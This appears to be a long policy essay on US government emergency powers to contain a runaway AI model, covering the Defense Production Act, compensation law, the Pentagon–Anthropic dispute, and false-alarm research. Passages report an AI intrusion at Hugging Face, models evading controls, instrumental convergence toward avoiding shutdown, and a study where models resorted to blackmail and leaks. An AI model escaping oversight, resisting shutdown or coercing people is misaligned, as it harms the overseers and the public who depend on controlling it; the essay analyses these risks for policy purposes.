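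AI incidents would be harder to classify as accidents or crimes than plane crashes are. When Hugging Face detected an intruder in July 2026, it did not know at first that the intruder was an AI model, or whose it was. A criminal could also release a model and claim that it had escaped. It might be unclear for the first few hours which of the two agencies should lead, so a plan would need to have the person on duty call both.

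## Would a plan make it easier to seize computing power from developers?

Whichever agency takes that first call will probably be giving orders about machines that somebody else owns. Free-market critics fear that once officials have a procedure for switching off a company's chips, they will soon find reasons to use the chips themselves. Congress has already passed a statute that presidents can use to direct private industry, and the Supreme Court has stopped one president from going further than Congress allowed. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use that statute against an AI developer, for reasons unrelated to loss of control.

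### Four acts that critics join together

People who warn about seizure may have any of these in mind:

- Officials order a developer to stop running a model. The chips stay on and can do other work.
- Officials order a data centre to stand idle, so nobody can use its chips.
- Officials redirect the chips, which means the owner keeps them but must run the government's work ahead of its customers'.
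- The government takes ownership of the chips, or of the company.

A plan for containing a runaway model may need to include the power to switch it off, and to idle a data centre if nobody can tell which machines the model is using.

Redirecting chips is harder to judge. After a serious escape, defenders might need a lot of compute to search for copies of the model, find the software flaws it was exploiting, or replace a service that hospitals had lost. A plan could reasonably set aside some compute for a few weeks for these purposes. It could not justify using the chips to design weapons or train the government's own frontier model, because neither would help contain the escaped model. Gruetzemacher's "allocation" controls are broad enough to cover all of these uses.

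Officials don't need to own computing hardware to respond to an emergency, and ownership would outlast the emergency. They can order the owner to shut down machines, preserve evidence or erase a model, and if the owner refuses, they can ask a court for temporary control.

A simple check for abuse is whether the chips are running, since containment means switching them off and officials who requisition them need them on. If officials close a data centre because it is dangerous and then restart it for their own work, either the danger has passed or they are taking a risk that they forbade the owner to take.

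### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, soon after the Korean War began. The original act let the president requisition equipment and materials for defence and pay for them, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) sets out the remaining powers.

The power closest to requisition is the priority order. The president can require a company to accept a federal contract and fulfil it before its other work, if he "deems [it] necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". He must also find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The government pays, and the company keeps its property. Officials could use such an order to put a security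 agency's computing job ahead of a cloud provider's commercial customers. It would be an awkward way to stop a model, since the power is designed to make companies supply things.

The act also lets the president demand information from companies. President Biden used this power to set reporting rules in his 2023 order on AI. Opponents complained that he was regulating a new technology with a law meant for mobilising industry. President Trump revoked the order, but that did not change the act, so a later president could try to demand the same reports. The maximum fine for refusing is $10,000, which is negligible for a large developer.

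A third part of the act pays for expanding production. The Defense Department used it in July 2025 to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, a rare earth mining company, and was set to become its largest shareholder. The company agreed to the sale, but the act does not mention buying shares, and members of Congress asked for the legal basis.

Presidents and Congress have both expanded the scope of the Defense Production Act. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes how administrations of both parties turned a wartime tool into a general tool of economic policy. Congress has expanded the definition of "national defense" to include emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. In October 2026, President Trump used the act to increase oil production, according to Jeyaretnam (2026), in *Trump Invokes Defense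 Production Act to Boost Oil Production*.

Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them, which it usually does. It has reauthorised parts of the act at least 53 times, although it let the powers lapse in October and November 2025. They were due to expire again on September 30, 2026, but a stopgap spending act moved the date to December 11 (Congressional Record, 2026). As of December 5, they have six days left unless Congress acts. In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for H.R. 7688, which would extend them to 2031 and limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That would be a real restriction, since the president now needs no declaration to issue one.

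### The steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War and with steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered the Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no authority to do it.

Two statutes let the president take property for defence, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. One was the Defense Production Act's former requisition power. The other, in the Selective Service Act of 1948, is still law and lets the president take over, with fair compensation, a plant that refuses an order for the armed forces. Congress had also considered letting presidents seize plants to stop strikes, but decided against it in 1947.

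Lawyers today mostly cite the case for a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions into three categories:

1. If Congress has authorised the action, the president's power is at its greatest.
2. If Congress has said nothing, the president may or may not share authority with Congress, and the answer tends to depend on events. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight".
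3. If the action goes against the will of Congress, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and courts should examine it closely.

A proper priority order for computing time would have Congress's authority. An order to idle a data centre would probably fall in the "zone of twilight", where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Taking ownership of a data centre would be the hardest to defend, because Congress once gave presidents a general power to requisition property and then let it lapse. A president could try the Selective Service Act instead, but that law covers articles and materials for the armed forces, and computing time is not obviously either.

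Jackson also thought the framers left a general emergency power out of the Constitution because they suspected that having one would tend to produce emergencies. He accepted emergency powers as long as someone other than the executive controlled them, which is close to Voigt's position.

### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told the company to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The fullest public account of what followed is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

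On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its contractors, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. This account of the meeting comes from Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not dispute it. Two days later, Amodei said in a public statement that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

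Hegseth threatened to use the act to compel a service, but there is no sign that he proposed to take Anthropic's chips. It is uncertain whether the act would have let him compel even the service. Rozenshtein argued at the time that this depended on what the government demanded. If the Pentagon wanted the model it already used, minus two clauses in a contract, it could present this as an ordinary priority order. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) described a threat to make the company tailor its model to the military's needs, which would mean ordering a product that Anthropic did not sell. Hegseth also told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, which would have made it difficult to call Claude scarce. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, Senators Elizabeth Warren and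 Andy Kim objected that Congress had passed the act to deal with emergencies and protect national security.

Hegseth did not invoke it. On February 27 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes, and so far the courts have disagreed.

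On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair procedure. She treated the threat to invoke the Defense Production Act as evidence against the government, because invoking it would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security, not a danger to it. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) replied for the America First Policy Institute that the judge gave too little weight to the military's need to rely on a critical supplier.

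The federal appeals court in Washington had refused in April to suspend the other designation, weighing financial harm to one company against judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war. On September 25 it ruled for the Pentagon (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still pending in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed three rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

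Neither decision settles whether the government could have used the Defense Production Act this way. But the dispute shows that officials can threaten to compel an AI company without a loss-of-control plan or an emergency. The Pentagon made its threat during a contract dispute, under a 76-year-old statute. This is good evidence that going without a plan does not protect developers, but much weaker evidence that a plan would be harmless, because a plan could still make the next threat more credible.

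### Who pays?

Under the Fifth Amendment, the US government must pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Courts have usually enforced this strictly when the government uses the property itself. During the Second World War, the Army took over a laundry in Omaha to wash soldiers' clothes. The Supreme Court held in 1949 that the owners were entitled to rent for the plant and to payment for customers they lost while the Army ran it.

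If the government instead ordered a developer to stop work, the owner would struggle to win compensation for a few weeks of idle chips. In 1942 the government closed the country's gold mines to shift miners and equipment to metals that the war effort needed more. In 1958 the Supreme Court denied the mine owners compensation, mainly because the government had never occupied or used the mines. Courts now usually weigh how much an order costs the owner, what the owner could reasonably have expected and what kind of action the government took. In 2002 the Supreme Court declined to rule that a 32-month halt on building around Lake Tahoe was automatically a taking.

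The government may not even have to pay for property it destroys. As Japanese troops approached Manila in December 1941, the US Army blew up oil companies' terminals there to keep them out of enemy hands. It paid for the fuel but not for the terminals, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1952. The principle is old and also covers pulling down a house to stop a fire from spreading. Its limits in peacetime are unclear. In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case of a Texas woman whose house police had wrecked while capturing a fugitive, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the question was important and unresolved.

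Customers have the weakest claim to compensation. In 1918 the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output, and a buyer lost a contract to purchase some of that steel at a low price. The Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that the government owed the buyer nothing, because it had taken the steel and not the contract.

A hypothetical data centre has 100,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour each. If a government order affected all of them for 18 days, the length of the June 2026 export controls, their rental value over that period would be 100,000 × $2 × 24 × 18, or $86.4 million.

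| The government's act | Who would probably bear the loss |
|---|---|
| Switches off one model | The developer loses sales; the data centre's owner can rent the chips to others |
| Idles the data centre | The owner loses up to $86.4 million, or its customers do if their contracts make them pay anyway |
| Redirects the chips with a priority order | Taxpayers pay the owner roughly $86.4 million; displaced customers bear their own losses |
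| Takes temporary possession | Taxpayers pay the owner $86.4 million, plus any damage |
| Takes ownership | Taxpayers pay the full market value, which would be $3 billion at $30,000 a chip |
| Destroys the chips to stop the model | The owner, if a court accepts that it was necessary |

These rules make containment cheap for the government and requisition expensive, which should discourage officials from moving from the first to the second. But they also give officials a reason to describe a requisition as containment. An owner who expects to lose $86.4 million also has a reason to keep quiet about a suspicious model for another day or two. A promise to pay for idle time, particularly after a false alarm, would reduce that temptation.

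Legislatures can also take away a right to compensation retrospectively. In 1964 Britain's highest court ruled that the government owed the Burmah Oil Company compensation for installations that British forces had destroyed in 1942 to keep them from the Japanese. The following year Parliament passed a retrospective act cancelling the debt.

### How one order becomes a precedent

In law, a precedent is a court decision that later courts must follow or at least consider. A president's action does not bind courts this way, but it can acquire legal weight. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote in the steel case that if presidents openly do something for a long time and Congress never objects, courts may treat the practice as part of the president's power. In 1981 the Supreme Court relied partly on this reasoning when it upheld an agreement with Iran that ended Americans' lawsuits in US courts. Presidents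 had been settling such claims for well over a century.

One order would not be enough to establish authority for later seizures. To justify taking the steel mills, Truman's lawyers cited earlier seizures, including President Roosevelt's takeover of an aircraft factory in 1941. Jackson had publicly defended that takeover as Roosevelt's attorney general, but as a Supreme Court justice he refused to treat it as authority for seizing the mills.

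Precedents matter more in practice than in court. Once officials have issued an order and nobody has overturned it, the next official can copy its text and knows which staff to ask, and the press is less surprised. Companies also learn from precedents. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute warned in February that the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic would show many other companies what the government was willing to do. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the appeals court's ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

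In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh argues that a first step can make a second more likely even if the two aren't logically connected, for example by making the second easier to carry out. If a government registers guns, it will find it easier to confiscate them later, even if everyone who voted for registration opposed confiscation.

A containment clause would make later requisition more likely only if some officials wanted the chips, something currently stopped them from taking the chips, and the clause weakened that obstacle. The first condition is easy to believe, given the demand for computing power. The clause might weaken the obstacle in three ways.

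A clause in the plan might give officials legal authority to seize computing power. This seems unlikely if the clause only lets them stop machines, because the Defense Production Act already goes further. The exception would be if H.R. 7688 became law. Priority orders would then require a declared emergency, and a loss-of-control plan that begins by declaring a national emergency could accidentally meet that condition. Planners could avoid this by not making the plan depend on such a declaration, or by ruling out the declaration's use for priority orders.

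The clause might make seizure easier by giving officials information and practice. This is the most plausible route, and it resembles Volokh's example of a gun register, which makes guns easier to confiscate. To idle a data centre quickly, officials need to know where it is, who runs it and how to reach them, and the same information would help someone take it over. The president can already demand much of this information, but a demand takes time and companies may resist, whereas an up-to-date file would be available immediately.

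The clause might also change what people consider normal. After two or three uncontroversial shutdowns, an order to "lend" the idle chips to a government laboratory might seem like a small step. Nobody has evidence on how likely this is for AI. The history of the Defense Production Act is mixed. Congress has widened the definition of national defence several times but has not revived the general requisition power in more than seventy years.

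### Investors and developers of open models

Investors may be slower to pay for data centres that the government could close or take. For an ordinary emergency, the direct cost looks small. The hypothetical data centre would earn about $1.75 billion in a full year, so a 1 percent annual chance of an unpaid 18-day closure would mean an expected loss of $864,000 a year, or about 0.05 percent of revenue. Investors have more reason to fear an order with no end date, or one aimed at a company officials dislike, because the possible loss has no obvious upper limit. Anthropic told the Washington court that the Pentagon's label, which did not involve seizing any chips, could cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

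Developers who publish their models' weights cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded, so a plan that held them responsible for stopping every copy would amount to a ban on open release. Planners can avoid this by addressing shutdown orders to whoever runs the machines. Redirecting chips could also hurt small developers more than large ones. Small developers mostly rent their compute, so a priority order would push their work back in the queue, while a large developer with its own data centres might get the government contract.

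Supporters of planning have a good reply to much of this, based on Jackson's categories. Truman lost partly because Congress had considered a seizure power and refused to grant it. Congress could similarly limit the president's power over compute by passing a containment law that lets officials stop a dangerous model but forbids them to use the chips for other work, copy the model for themselves or take ownership. A president who did any of these things anyway would be defying Congress and would have the weakest possible claim to authority. No such law exists today, so a president could at least argue that Congress had left the question open.

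A plan can limit seizures only if the limits are in a statute. The executive can promise in its own plan not to requisition anything, but it can rewrite that plan at any time. The statute would also have to name the Defense Production Act, since otherwise officials could stop a model under the new law and claim its chips under the old one.

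## Does planning for an unproven threat cost officials their credibility?

Some critics who don't object to emergency powers and don't own data centres still think that preparing for a loss of control is a mistake. They argue that if officials warn the public about a threat that never comes, people will be slower to believe the next warning. They also argue that a government can only work on so many problems at once, so preparing for such a threat would leave too little attention for the harm that AI already does.

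The worry about credibility rests on how people respond to warnings, and researchers have tested it on other dangers, mainly tornadoes. A separate worry is that a government will neglect other problems while it plans for a loss of control. How much either worry matters depends partly on how likely a loss of control is.

### The case that extinction talk is a distraction

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make the fullest argument about distraction in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a reply to the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They point out that governments pass a limited number of laws each year and that researchers can study only some of the possible dangers. They compare the fear of extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely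 bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so on this reasoning extinction outranks every other problem, however unlikely it is. In practice people don't set priorities this way. For example, governments spend relatively little on deflecting asteroids.

They also consider extinction by a rogue AI very unlikely, because AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. A system could do without people only if mining, shipping, chip-making and construction were all automatic. Each step toward that would be a "checkpoint" where people could notice the danger and intervene. Rules designed for a future superintelligence could also make present problems worse. For instance, limits on publishing models might prevent a runaway system, but they could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

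In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) suspects that the distraction is deliberate. The essay, published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, contrasts AI companies with cigarette makers, who from 1953 answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives' talk of enormous future dangers makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built. Several executives called for a pause on new language models in March 2023, but none of them paused. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction and then praised the voluntary rules that American AI companies had designed. She later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

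This sequence of events doesn't show that talk of extinction caused the retreat. AI companies had commercial reasons to oppose the act anyway, and Abiri's evidence suggests that fear of losing to China has been a powerful argument against AI rules. People in the industry also disagree. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, helped write the essay playing down extinction.

In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments, with 10,800 participants, that tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract the public from AI's immediate harms. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

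Unlike a newspaper reader, a ministry has to divide up a budget. Britain's AI Security Institute dropped bias as a topic in 2025. Critics predict this kind of loss, but most of the institute's new priorities were about misuse by people rather than loss of control.

Richards and colleagues object only to making the risk of extinction a top global priority. They support some research on unlikely catastrophes, and they think flawed systems of limited intelligence are more likely than a superintelligence to cause mass deaths by accident. Their argument is compatible with planning to contain such flawed systems. Their checkpoints would require some planning, since a checkpoint is useful only if somebody is watching for it and knows what to do when it is reached.

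### Would an AI system seek power?

Much of the fear about losing control rests on the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so advanced AI systems will tend to seek it. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that it combines several claims of very different strength:

- Power would help agents with many different goals.
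- Many agents are likely to pursue power.
- Many agents are likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Money helps with most things people want, but most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about fairness and other people. The argument for catastrophe depends on the last claim in the list, which evidence for the first claim does not establish.

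The best-known attempt to prove a version of the idea mathematically, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, compares how many options an agent keeps open under different choices. In a simplified example, an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room where it can settle in state A or state B. The rewards for shutdown, A and B are 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Four of the six possible orders put the highest reward in the room, because two of the three outcomes are there. An agent that gives enough weight to future rewards should therefore avoid shutdown in those four cases.

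Thorstad answers that this argument counts the goals an agent might have, which is little evidence of the goals developers actually give it. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large group of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and the room still has two, the highest reward will be in Dreamland in ten cases out of twelve. If this way of counting were a good guide to behaviour, developers could make most AI systems safe by adding harmless states like these. Avoiding shutdown also falls far short of taking power from humanity.

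Thorstad's own evidence that AI systems understand human values is weaker. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly. It refused on moral grounds. But a model may behave differently when carrying out a task than when answering a question. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of Britain's upper house, cites a study of a simulated company in which models with harmless business goals resorted to blackmail and leaked sensitive information.

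Thorstad shows that the leading arguments for catastrophe have gaps, which is a good reason for officials not to present catastrophe as an established fact. Planning can be justified even if those arguments fail, because a model could escape human oversight and do serious damage without seeking power over anyone.

### How likely do officials and experts think it is?

In its briefing for a debate on January 8, 2026, the House of Lords Library wrote that experts agreed AI systems could not yet undermine human control, but disagreed about when, if ever, this would become a significant risk. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which 30 countries commissioned, found only "rudimentary versions" of some of the relevant abilities. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute reported that some of the abilities a model would need to evade control were improving. The next International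 AI Safety Report, in February 2026, again found that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, and that experts differed widely on its likelihood.

The briefing also describes a passive loss of control, in which people stop supervising AI systems properly because they trust them too much, cannot follow their decisions, or face competitors who have automated more. This is less dramatic than a model escaping and requires no hostile behaviour by the model.

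All these assessments came before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which makes it hard to argue that models can never get around human controls. But Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, so we can infer little from it about the chance of an irreversible loss of control.

Surveys show that experts still disagree about the risk. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of them gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record of predictions, put it at 0.38 percent. The two groups spent months trying to persuade each other and hardly changed their estimates. These figures are older than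 the models that caused the summer's incidents, and extinction is only the most extreme result of losing control. Officials therefore can't give the public a precise probability without claiming to know more than anyone does.

### American opinion after the summer of 2026

By September 2026, most Americans already took the threat seriously. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, cite a Politico poll in which six in ten adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would "someday destroy humanity" and half wanted to pause development. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) apparently reports the same poll, but describes people who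 saw at least a moderate risk as fearing it. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worry that models will act on their own to harm people, but would rather slow development than stop it.

They also expect the government to act. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults taken from September 24 to 28, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Democrats and Republicans gave this similar priority (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

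*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which 67 percent disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI and 39 percent said neither party could be trusted to handle it well. Among Quinnipiac's respondents, 74 percent had little or no trust in AI company leaders. Officials therefore have little credibility to waste, as critics say. But the polls contain no sign that Americans think the government has worried too much about AI.

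The polls also give the critics some support. When Quinnipiac asked which was the greater concern, 52 percent chose people using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose autonomous AI. Fifty-three percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. That share had barely changed since March, so the summer's incidents don't seem to have altered people's general view of the technology. None of these polls is evidence about the danger itself, since most respondents know only what they have read or heard about it.

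### A plan, a warning and a false alarm

Officials can prepare for a threat without issuing a public warning, though people who raise the credibility objection often treat the two as the same. A ministry can keep a plan with telephone numbers and a list of tasks without asking anything of the public, and if the plan is never used, few people will notice. A warning, however, requires officials to ask people to believe something, and a false alarm leads people to act unnecessarily. A needless shutdown order would be a damaging false alarm because hospitals and businesses would lose a service they depend on.

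Officials can publish a plan without promoting it. A ministry could put one on its website without holding a press conference, much as governments publish plans for animal diseases. Keeping the plan secret could itself damage trust, since a journalist who uncovers it will reasonably ask what else it contains.

Officials can also warn the public without promising a disaster. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, raised the possibility of AI systems that evade human control. He mentioned "the risk of hype and scaremongering" and said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", but that it would be reckless to ignore the potential for harm. His warning will still have been accurate if no loss of control ever happens. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026), a study of volcano warnings, cites evidence that being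 open about uncertainty can preserve credibility even when forecasts are imperfect. It suggests presenting alerts as signs of higher risk, like the fire-danger ratings in dry regions, so that an alert doesn't look false when no eruption follows.

### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, so they are useful for studying the "cry wolf" effect. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across areas where different shares of warnings were false alarms, controlling for other factors. They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 percent.

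That would be a large effect, and some forecasters believe it is real. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes a forecaster in Birmingham, Alabama, where almost 80 percent of warnings were false. The forecaster had "no doubt" that false alarms killed people in 2011. But Simmons and Sutter measured casualties and could not observe whether the victims had ignored a warning.

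For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 residents of counties that had just had a tornado or a warning, covering 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, which supports the cry-wolf effect. However, residents had little idea how common false alarms were. Nearly two-thirds rated their frequency at 1 or 2 out of 10, although in most of these areas more than half of all warnings were false. It is hard to see how a false alarm rate that people hadn't noticed could make them lose faith in warnings, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result. Only 11 percent of the households they tried to reach took part.

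A later study found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and compared their answers with official records. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act. The study may have found no effect because false alarms were common almost everywhere in the sample. In the average county, about 87 percent of warnings were false, and about 30 percent of respondents lived in counties where every recent warning had been false, so there were few counties with mostly accurate warnings to compare against.

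Most research on hurricanes and floods has also found little or no cry-wolf effect, according to Trainor and colleagues. False alarms probably weaken people's response to warnings, but much less than the fable suggests. Even in places where most warnings are wrong, many people still take shelter.

AI officials could not count on the same patience. People in tornado country know that tornadoes are real, because one hits somewhere nearby every few years, and an hour in the basement is a minor inconvenience. A government that mistakenly shut down a widely used model would cause much more disruption, and might have no real catastrophe to point to. The reason for the mistake would also matter. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41 percent described a reasonable forecast that didn't come true, but 35 percent described a warning issued without good cause, and a few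 of those said that someone had lied to them. People are more likely to judge an agency charitably if it publishes its evidence after a false alarm.

### Swine flu and the year 2000

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu virus resembling the one scientists then blamed for the 1918 pandemic. Tests suggested that the virus had infected about 200 others at the base. In March President Gerald Ford announced a campaign to vaccinate every American. The pandemic never came, but by December more than 40 million people had received the vaccine. The government stopped the campaign that month because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case per 100,000 people.

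The campaign embarrassed the government, and the director of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job. It is harder to show that it made Americans distrust later vaccines, because pollsters did not track this well at the time. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the episode for the government in 1978, criticised officials for deciding too much at once. Officials had to order the vaccine early because it took months to make, but they could have stored it until a second outbreak appeared instead of committing in March to injecting everyone. Stockpiling would have avoided most of the damage to their credibility, which came from the public campaign.

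The year 2000 problem was different because the fault certainly existed. Many programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. The Commerce Department estimated that American businesses and government agencies spent about $100 billion on repairs. Very little went wrong when the date arrived, although a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

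People still disagree about whether the Y2K repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was exaggerated. Countries that started late, such as Italy, also had few failures, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. But those countries used a lot of software that foreign suppliers had already repaired. Officials who contain an AI system early would face the same dispute, because a successful response can leave no visible evidence that it was needed.

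### Why most alarms about a rare event are false

Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms if the event it looks for is rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that investigators review reports of odd behaviour by AI models, and that 1 in every 1,000 cases is a real loss of control. Their test correctly flags 99 percent of the real cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 cases, the results would be:

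| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real loss of control (100 cases) | 99 | 1 |
| Harmless (99,900 cases) | 999 | 98,901 |

The test raises 1,098 alarms, of which 99, or about 9 percent, are real. An official who ordered a shutdown after every alarm would be wrong ten times out of eleven.

During the pandemic, *Diagnostic tool or screening programme?* (2020) warned that if mass testing wrongly told people to isolate when few were infected, they might ignore instructions later, when the virus was spreading widely. Engineers often set alarms to go off at the slightest irregularity so as not to miss a real emergency, but this produces more false alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) reports that operators who experience frequent false alarms respond more slowly or less often.

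A single alarm should therefore trigger only minor steps that officials can easily reverse, such as calling the developer, saving the records and asking someone to look more closely. Drastic steps need further evidence. In the example, a second test with the same accuracy would flag 98 of the 99 real cases and about 10 of the 999 harmless ones, so about 91 percent of the cases flagged by both tests would be real.

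This works only if the two tests' errors are independent. If both rely on the same misleading log file, the second adds almost nothing. The 99 percent detection rate is also optimistic for a model that hides its actions. A second test also takes time, during which an escaped model could spread, so investigators would need to have it ready in advance.

### The cost of having no plan

Supporters of planning reply that officials also lose trust when a disaster finds them unprepared. Lim and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Ripberger and others, which found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the National Weather Service.

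In 1976 officials evacuated about 70,000 people from around the volcano La Soufrière in Guadeloupe, but the major eruption they feared did not happen. Scientists quarrelled publicly about the decision, but according to the study of volcano warnings, people later judged it justified. In November 1985 the Colombian volcano Nevado del Ruiz erupted, and mudflows killed about 23,000 people, most of them in the town of Armero. A month earlier, scientists had published a map showing that the town was in danger. The volcanologist Barry Voight concluded that the authorities had been unwilling to accept the consequences of an early evacuation or a false alarm. Their fear of a false alarm contributed to the deaths and to a far worse loss of trust than a false alarm would have caused.

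These cases may overstate the argument, because historians remember the disasters officials failed to prepare for better than the many threats they ignored without consequence. Volcanoes are also known to erupt, whereas nobody has yet seen a catastrophic loss of control of AI. But the argument doesn't require catastrophe to be likely. Suppose officials would lose 50 times as much trust by being caught without a plan as by writing one that nobody uses. The plan would be worthwhile if the chance of needing it were above 2 percent. If officials would lose half as much trust from a national warning campaign as from being caught unprepared, the chance would have to be above 50 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show why the same uncertainty can justify a modest plan without justifying a public campaign. This reasoning also avoids Pascal's wager, because the loss is finite and could come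 from an incident far smaller than extinction.

After July 2026, officials would struggle to call even a moderately damaging escape unforeseeable, and most Americans expect them to keep AI under control. The credibility objection is therefore weak against a quiet plan but strong against confident public predictions or shutdowns based on thin evidence. The objection that planning distracts from other work depends more on the size of the effort. A few officials can update a contact list and run an exercise each year without taking much from work on fraud or discrimination. A large new agency would compete with that work for money and skilled staff, and its supporters would need better evidence of the threat than anyone has now.

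## Which limits can be written into emergency powers over AI, and do current proposals have them?

A ministry that keeps a contact list and runs one exercise a year has little power to abuse. Since July 2026, several members of Congress have proposed much broader powers, in at least five bills and drafts that would let federal officials stop a frontier model. None of them is law as of December 5, so legislators can still decide which conditions officials must meet.

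### Nine limits and what they prevent

The hypothetical plan described earlier would let a minister close any data centre without waiting for a court. Officials could misuse that power in several ways, and each of the usual limits on emergency powers deals with only one or two of them.

A defined trigger prevents officials from calling any inconvenient event an emergency, but only if outsiders can check afterwards whether the trigger occurred. For example, they could check whether a model had copied itself to machines its developer did not control, but not whether it had "posed a serious threat".

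A duty to choose the narrowest effective measure prevents officials from responding to a small incident with a broad order. They might block one account, disable one of the model's abilities, suspend the whole model or close the building, but they would have to explain why a smaller step would not work.

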